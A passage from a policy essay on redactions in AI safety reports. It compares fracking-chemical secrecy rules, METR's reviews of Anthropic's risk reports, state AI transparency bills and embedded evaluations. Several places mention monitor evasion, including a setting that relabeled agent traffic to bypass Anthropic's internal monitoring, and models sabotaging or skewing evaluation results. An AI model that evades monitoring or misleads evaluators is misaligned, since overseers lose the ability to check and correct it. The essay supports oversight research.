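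The best test for pretext would be whether companies withhold the more toxic chemicals more often. Outsiders can run only a rough version of this test because they don't know what the withheld chemicals are. Trickey and colleagues looked up the ten fracking chemicals that are most toxic when swallowed, according to figures collected for EPA. Companies had disclosed two of them, propargyl alcohol on 27% of forms and acrylamide on 22%, which is evidence against a general policy of hiding the worst ingredients. Three others, including hexavalent chromium, didn't appear on any form, which could mean that nobody used them or that every company that did withheld their names.

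Underhill and colleagues report that corrosion inhibitors, friction reducers and surfactants had the most withheld ingredients. Service companies compete to sell these products, so the pattern fits genuine commercial secrecy better than fear of how neighbors would react. It would also fit a company hiding a toxic corrosion inhibitor, since a product can be both valuable and harmful.

In 2014, Baker Hughes, one of Halliburton's largest competitors, began to disclose all the chemicals in its fracking fluids, which counts against the claim that secrecy is necessary. Katherine O'Brien, an Earthjustice lawyer, told High Country News that there would be a "snowball effect", as each company that disclosed made it harder for the others to maintain that they couldn't. This had not happened by 2018, when 87% of the forms with separate lists still withheld something. Baker Hughes's rivals could still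 say, without having to prove it, that their own formulas were easier to copy.

Asking for proof would help distinguish pretextual claims from genuine ones. Suppose 20% of confidentiality claims are pretexts, and a regulator demands detailed support for every claim. Companies then drop 70% of the pretextual claims, along with 20% of the genuine ones because they decide the secret isn't worth the paperwork. A dropped claim would have a 47% chance of having been a pretext, and a claim the company went on to support would have a 9% chance. Without the demand for support, the estimate for every claim would stay at 20%.

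### What carries over to AI safety reports

The four questions in the Wyoming settlement would work almost unchanged for AI developers.

| Question for a chemical company | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Has anyone disclosed the chemical elsewhere? | Does the information appear in a launch post, a talk or another regulator's form? |
| How does the company keep it confidential? | Which partners and customers have seen it, and did they promise to keep it secret? |
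| How unusual is it in the industry? | Do other developers use the same method or publish the same kind of figure? |
| How would naming it reveal the formula? | What could a rival or an attacker do with it that they can't do now? |

A developer with a genuine claim should find these questions easy to answer. But someone has to read the answers and be prepared to reject some of them, or the review will become a formality, as the plaintiffs said it had in Wyoming.

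Developers could also borrow the idea of separate lists. Suppose a developer tests its safeguards against 12 kinds of harmful request, and the safeguards stop 99% of attempts in ten categories, 70% in another and 65% in the last. The developer could publish all 12 rates without saying which category each belongs to. Customers and regulators would learn how bad the worst results are, which the average of about 94% would hide. Publishing each rate next to its category would show attackers where to try. Without the categories, they would have to find the weak ones by trial and error, which takes time, and the developer might notice.

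The fracking studies also show how to count redactions. It is better to count the withheld items and assess how much each one matters, as METR did with the five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, than to measure the share of reports with at least one redaction. That share would make almost every careful developer look secretive, since a long document nearly always contains something worth protecting.

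AI reports have nothing like the CAS number. Every fracking form has fields for the same facts about each ingredient, so a blank or an entry of "proprietary" is easy to spot. AI developers decide which tests to run, what to call them and which to mention. A standard list of questions that every developer had to answer, even if only with "withheld" or "not tested", would make it possible to count secrecy claims.

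Outsiders can also check some fracking disclosures by testing water wells for chemicals that no company reported. They can test public AI models in a similar way, but they cannot examine what a company's models did on its internal systems. False or incomplete reports about internal use are therefore harder to catch.

The excuse about suppliers is weaker for AI developers, because they run most of their own tests and know the results. They do sometimes owe secrecy to others, for example under a data license, but they can usually say who requires it.

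Separate lists also work only when the ingredients are harmless to name. Telling the public that a fluid contains methanol doesn't help anyone commit a crime, so the company has only its recipe to protect. But a single piece of hazardous information may be dangerous by itself. For example, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards would be just as harmful in an unlabeled list.

California could insist on full disclosure because companies that want its oil have to drill there. Most AI safety reports are still voluntary, so a developer that finds questions about a redaction too burdensome can leave the subject out of its next report. Requirements to justify secrecy are therefore safest when the law also requires the report, as some newer rules on redaction in AI reports do.

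## Checking redactions: outside reviewers and legal rules

Someone who has read the unredacted text can compare a removed passage with the developer's reason for removing it. In Wyoming, a state official did this and approved nearly every request. For AI developers, the outside reviewer has mostly been METR, which has seen unredacted risk reports with the developers' permission and published its opinion of the redactions. Legislators have also written rules on what a developer may remove from a safety document.

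### METR's four criteria

The method comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. It gave METR the full text along with the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on four aspects of the redactions:

- scope, meaning what kind of information Anthropic removed and how much
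- justification, meaning whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- balance, meaning whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
- materiality, meaning whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report

Checking a redaction's justification comes closest to testing for pretext. Outsiders also asked whether the five omissions from the GPT-4 report were justified, but they had to guess what the missing text contained. Checking balance is better for catching honest over-caution, where the developer has a real reason but gives it too much weight. Checking materiality shows whether readers can rely on the public version. A well-justified redaction can still remove something readers need to check the conclusion, as two did in 2025.

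### What METR found

METR described the 2025 redactions as relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the redactions didn't affect the rest of the text. METR agreed that the hidden details would plausibly help competitors, and thought that publishing them would have done little or nothing for transparency or safety.

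Two of the redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. One covered how Anthropic ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, including an estimate of the increase in *effective compute*. This is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it reflects better methods as well as more hardware. METR used this information to assess Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks. The other redaction covered the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which helped METR decide whether the report's conclusions applied to both.

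METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but recommended summarizing them. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute, along with some details on how the two Opus models differed. Readers had to take the estimate on trust, as did METR, which couldn't directly verify it.

In March 2026, METR applied the same criteria to the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and found the small faults described earlier: two imprecise labels and one passage that Anthropic could have published in part. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

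These labeling errors are a reason not to assume pretext. The passage mislabeled as intellectual property was still commercially sensitive, and the safety label was incomplete rather than false. A developer hiding a scandal would more likely have put a respectable label on text that didn't fit it. METR looked for that and didn't find it.

Suppose that 20 of 100 redactions are pretexts, and that a reviewer who reads the redacted text accepts the stated reason for 95% of the genuine redactions and 40% of the pretexts. Some pretexts will pass because the text contains a trade secret as well as something embarrassing. The reviewer endorses 76 genuine redactions and 8 pretexts, so an endorsement lowers the probability of pretext from 20% to about 10%. The reviewer objects to 4 genuine redactions and 12 pretexts, so an objection raises the probability to 75%.

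Five endorsements in one report shouldn't count as five independent pieces of evidence, because the same people at Anthropic probably made all five decisions and METR judged them all in the same way. Anthropic also knew that METR would read the passages, which gave it a reason to redact carefully. The result therefore doesn't apply to developers that let no outsider read what they redact.

METR's more serious objections were to the public text. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. But Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that three had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic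 followed up. METR thought that the report somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured the five.

METR (2026) found a similar problem when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report*. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR thought the section's evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Neither survey problem involved a redaction, so a reviewer who checked only the redactions would have missed both.

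### What the reviewer doesn't see

Reading the unredacted report doesn't show reviewers what the developer left out, because that information is missing from the full version too. METR's March review, for example, didn't judge what Anthropic had left out.

In 2025, METR partly addressed this problem by asking Anthropic to confirm an "assurance checklist" of statements about the model. These included that nobody had observed the model trying to make evaluation results misleading, and that Anthropic had shared everything else researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities might be. METR couldn't publish the answers, but a developer that wanted to leave out a bad result would have had to give a false answer rather than stay silent.

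The checklist also exposed a mistake. Anthropic at first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the kind of pressure OpenAI had wanted to avoid with o1. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic apparently hadn't known the right answer until then, so the original error looks like ignorance rather than concealment.

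METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. One interview is a weak check on a company of Anthropic's size, but more interviews could make omissions much harder to hide, since everyone interviewed would have to leave out the same facts.

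All of this depended on Anthropic's consent. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its work. METR therefore wouldn't lose a fee by criticizing a developer, but it could lose access.

### Who approves the reviewer's report

A developer that lets a reviewer see everything may still control what the reviewer publishes. Publication terms have varied, even between reviews of the same company.

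| Review | Developer's control over publication | Effect that METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the post | METR removed some details, with no effect on its conclusions or tone |
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the document | Anthropic made no changes |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Anthropic reviewed the document and could veto it | METR reworded one minor point |
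| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Companies could redact their own nonpublic information or withdraw, but had no right to approve the report | METR removed some supporting details |

Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from the GPT-5 post: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He thought the review was reasonable because METR hadn't intended the post as formal oversight. His list lets readers see that the missing material fits a concern for confidentiality, at least in outline.

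OpenAI has continued to require approval, and METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under that condition. METR (2026) stated at the top of its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". Lawyers are an obvious choice for checking that a report doesn't break a non-disclosure agreement, but a communications team normally looks after a company's image. Its involvement makes it harder for outsiders to rule out that OpenAI also considered how the findings would look, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI changed any of them.

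The *Frontier Risk Report* gave METR more freedom. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got a courtesy draft a week before publication but couldn't block it. METR was frank about the remaining limits:

- A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its nonpublic information.
- METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
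- METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies.
- It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR stood by its conclusions and said that no other important information was redacted, but it made that judgment while wanting the companies to take part again. One commenter on the post thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

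### What the laws let developers redact

A law can give reviewers powers that don't depend on a developer's invitation. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) compares four state bills that would make developers publish their safety frameworks. All four allowed redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety, national security or cybersecurity. They also required developers to describe and justify each redaction as far as they could without defeating its purpose, but they differed in who could check the redactions.

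| Bill, as of September 2025 | Who could ask for the unredacted text | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody | No |
| New York | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | No |
| Michigan | Attorney general | Yearly |
| Illinois | Attorney general | Yearly |

None of the bills had a procedure for contesting a redaction. In the three states where officials could ask for the full text, the bills didn't require them to ask or specify what they could do with it. The auditors in Michigan and Illinois would have checked compliance with the redaction rules, among many other things. Hattingh doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle trade secret disputes.

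The table shows what legislators were considering in 2025, and the final laws may differ. California passed SB 53, which protects trade secrets and lets developers file their summaries of internal risk assessments confidentially. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It also credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois.

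Two of the newer regimes rely more on outsiders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 makes large developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. These companies also give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator sees them whether or not the public does. However, an auditor who checks that a developer explained each redaction may not check whether the explanation is true, and an evaluator who tests a model may never see the redacted text.

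### Hattingh's two fixes

One of Hattingh's two complaints about the bills was that even an honest redaction could make a safety framework useless. Suppose a developer invents an efficient test for dangerous abilities that a rival could copy from the basic idea alone. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and the public couldn't judge whether the test was any good.

He also complained about doubtful claims. The legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover research ideas, failed experiments, and even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular ability. A developer with a different reason for secrecy can usually argue that the information qualifies, and normally only a court case would settle whether it does. If nobody can bring that case, the law in effect treats every redaction as valid.

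He proposed a limit on what developers may redact and a procedure for enforcing it. Under the limit, developers couldn't use trade secrecy to withhold information that was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. They could still redact it on other grounds, such as public safety. The procedure would have four steps:

1. The developer submits its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general.
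2. The attorney general evaluates them.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can respond and suggest another way of disclosing the information.
4. The developer publishes the updated framework.

US law already has similar rules. Companies can be required to defend their secrecy claims about hazardous chemicals, and members of the public can petition to have those claims challenged. Hattingh also cites a California provision that exempts some health and safety data from trade secrecy, and a proposed federal law on AI liability that would let developers seeking its protection redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

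METR's two reviews show how the limit might work in practice. It would probably allow the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, since METR thought that publishing the redacted text wouldn't significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk. The 2025 estimate of effective compute is a harder case because METR relied on it, so one could argue that the public needed it too. But METR was satisfied with a summary, which Hattingh's third step could allow.

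### Objections to forcing disclosure

The most serious legal objection comes from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. US courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't, without compensation, publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy. The agency could publish data submitted after the law stopped promising secrecy. The outcome depended on whether Monsanto, when it invested in the information, could reasonably expect the government not to disclose it.

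Hattingh treats this objection as a reason to act early. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a state law that would have allowed officials to publish the ingredients of tobacco products. The court found that the companies could reasonably expect secrecy, even though nobody had promised it, because they had long been allowed to keep their ingredients secret. If AI laws protect every trade secret now, developers may be able to argue the same when a state later wants more disclosure. A state could also tie disclosure to a benefit such as registration, or offer a way to claim compensation.

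He was less worried about free speech, reasoning that a state may require factual commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to safety. The later xAI case suggests that such requirements are less secure than he thought, since free speech was the claim Judge Bernal thought the company might eventually win. But the law in that case required summaries of training data, and a state might find it easier to defend a requirement to disclose catastrophic risks.

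Developers can also object to the work involved. Hattingh replies that most redactions would never come near the limit, and that developers would still decide what to put in a framework and how to word it. That freedom reduces the work but weakens the remedy, because a developer that expects a dispute over redacting a procedure can instead describe it vaguely or leave it out. A list of topics that every framework must cover would make this harder.

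Choosing a reviewer is also difficult. Attorneys general can sue the developers whose secrets they read, as California's sued OpenAI, and their offices may lack the technical staff to judge a claim. Hattingh allows for an independent administrative body to review claims instead. That body would still need the time and willingness to reject some claims, and Wyoming's supervisor rarely rejected any.

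A developer could also avoid the limit, which applies only to trade secrets, by labeling the same passage a security risk. METR's small corrections to Anthropic's labels suggest that companies don't always apply labels precisely even when they gain nothing from mislabeling, so a reviewer should judge the text as well as the label.

### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded assessment* gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's own offices. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. In one, changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring altogether. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating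 the attack on Hugging Face.

Working on site addresses the reasonable objection that every additional copy of unredacted material can leak. METR (2026) reported that it handles such information under six levels of confidentiality. Even so, it reported that thieves stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. The consequences were limited, but METR treated both incidents as near-misses. Evaluators who read documents on a company laptop in the company's office don't need to keep copies elsewhere.

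The arrangement also helps with omissions, because evaluators can compare documents with live systems and ask staff about gaps. They therefore depend less on what the developer put in a report. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't see. Sharing documents may also open some of them to legal demands, as one would expect from the cases on selective waiver.

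In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Amodei proposed that a developer could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavorable. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similarly narrow right to redact, with evaluators keeping editorial control and stating whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. They also want detailed public reports at least every three months.

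A ban on redacting unfavorable findings addresses pretext directly, but letting companies redact "commercially sensitive" information could undo much of it. A finding that a company's monitoring misses a third of attacks might drive away customers, which makes the finding commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense. The rule would be much stronger if companies could redact only information that a competitor could use, as in the Wyoming court's narrow definition of a trade secret, and not information that is damaging because it makes the company look bad.

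Redactions made for security reasons are easier to limit by time. The setting that bypassed Anthropic's monitoring would have been useful to a misbehaving agent until the company fixed the flaw. A developer could fairly ask to delay publishing a finding like that, and the evaluator could publish the miss rate right away and the method after the fix.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings but still require it to disclose that the assessment took place, its purpose and its dates. This could persuade reluctant companies to take part. The required disclosure strongly affects what readers can infer. Suppose 20 of 100 assessments are seriously critical, and developers block half of those along with 5% of the others for honest reasons. Readers see 86 reports, of which 10, or 12%, are critical. If companies withdraw silently, readers will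 conclude that about 12% of assessments are critical, when the true figure is 20%. If readers know about all 100 assessments, they can work out that 14 reports are missing. Because 10 of those 14 are critical, a blocked report is a warning sign.

The earlier terms were looser than either proposal. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms, though the evaluators explained how significant the redactions were. The evaluators could not query the model involved.

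Before these commitments, none of the 12 companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. All 12 scored 0% on this criterion, one of 65 in the assessment. That included Anthropic, which had the best score for transparency about evaluation results, at 77%.

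The absence of a promise doesn't show that any company suppressed a report, and Stelling and colleagues note that written commitments may not reflect actual practice. By METR's account of its 2025 review, Anthropic changed nothing, which was better than its framework required. But a written promise would give outsiders something to hold a developer to. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. Putting the promise in its framework would expose a developer to legal risk, so the promise would be more credible than a chief executive's public statement.
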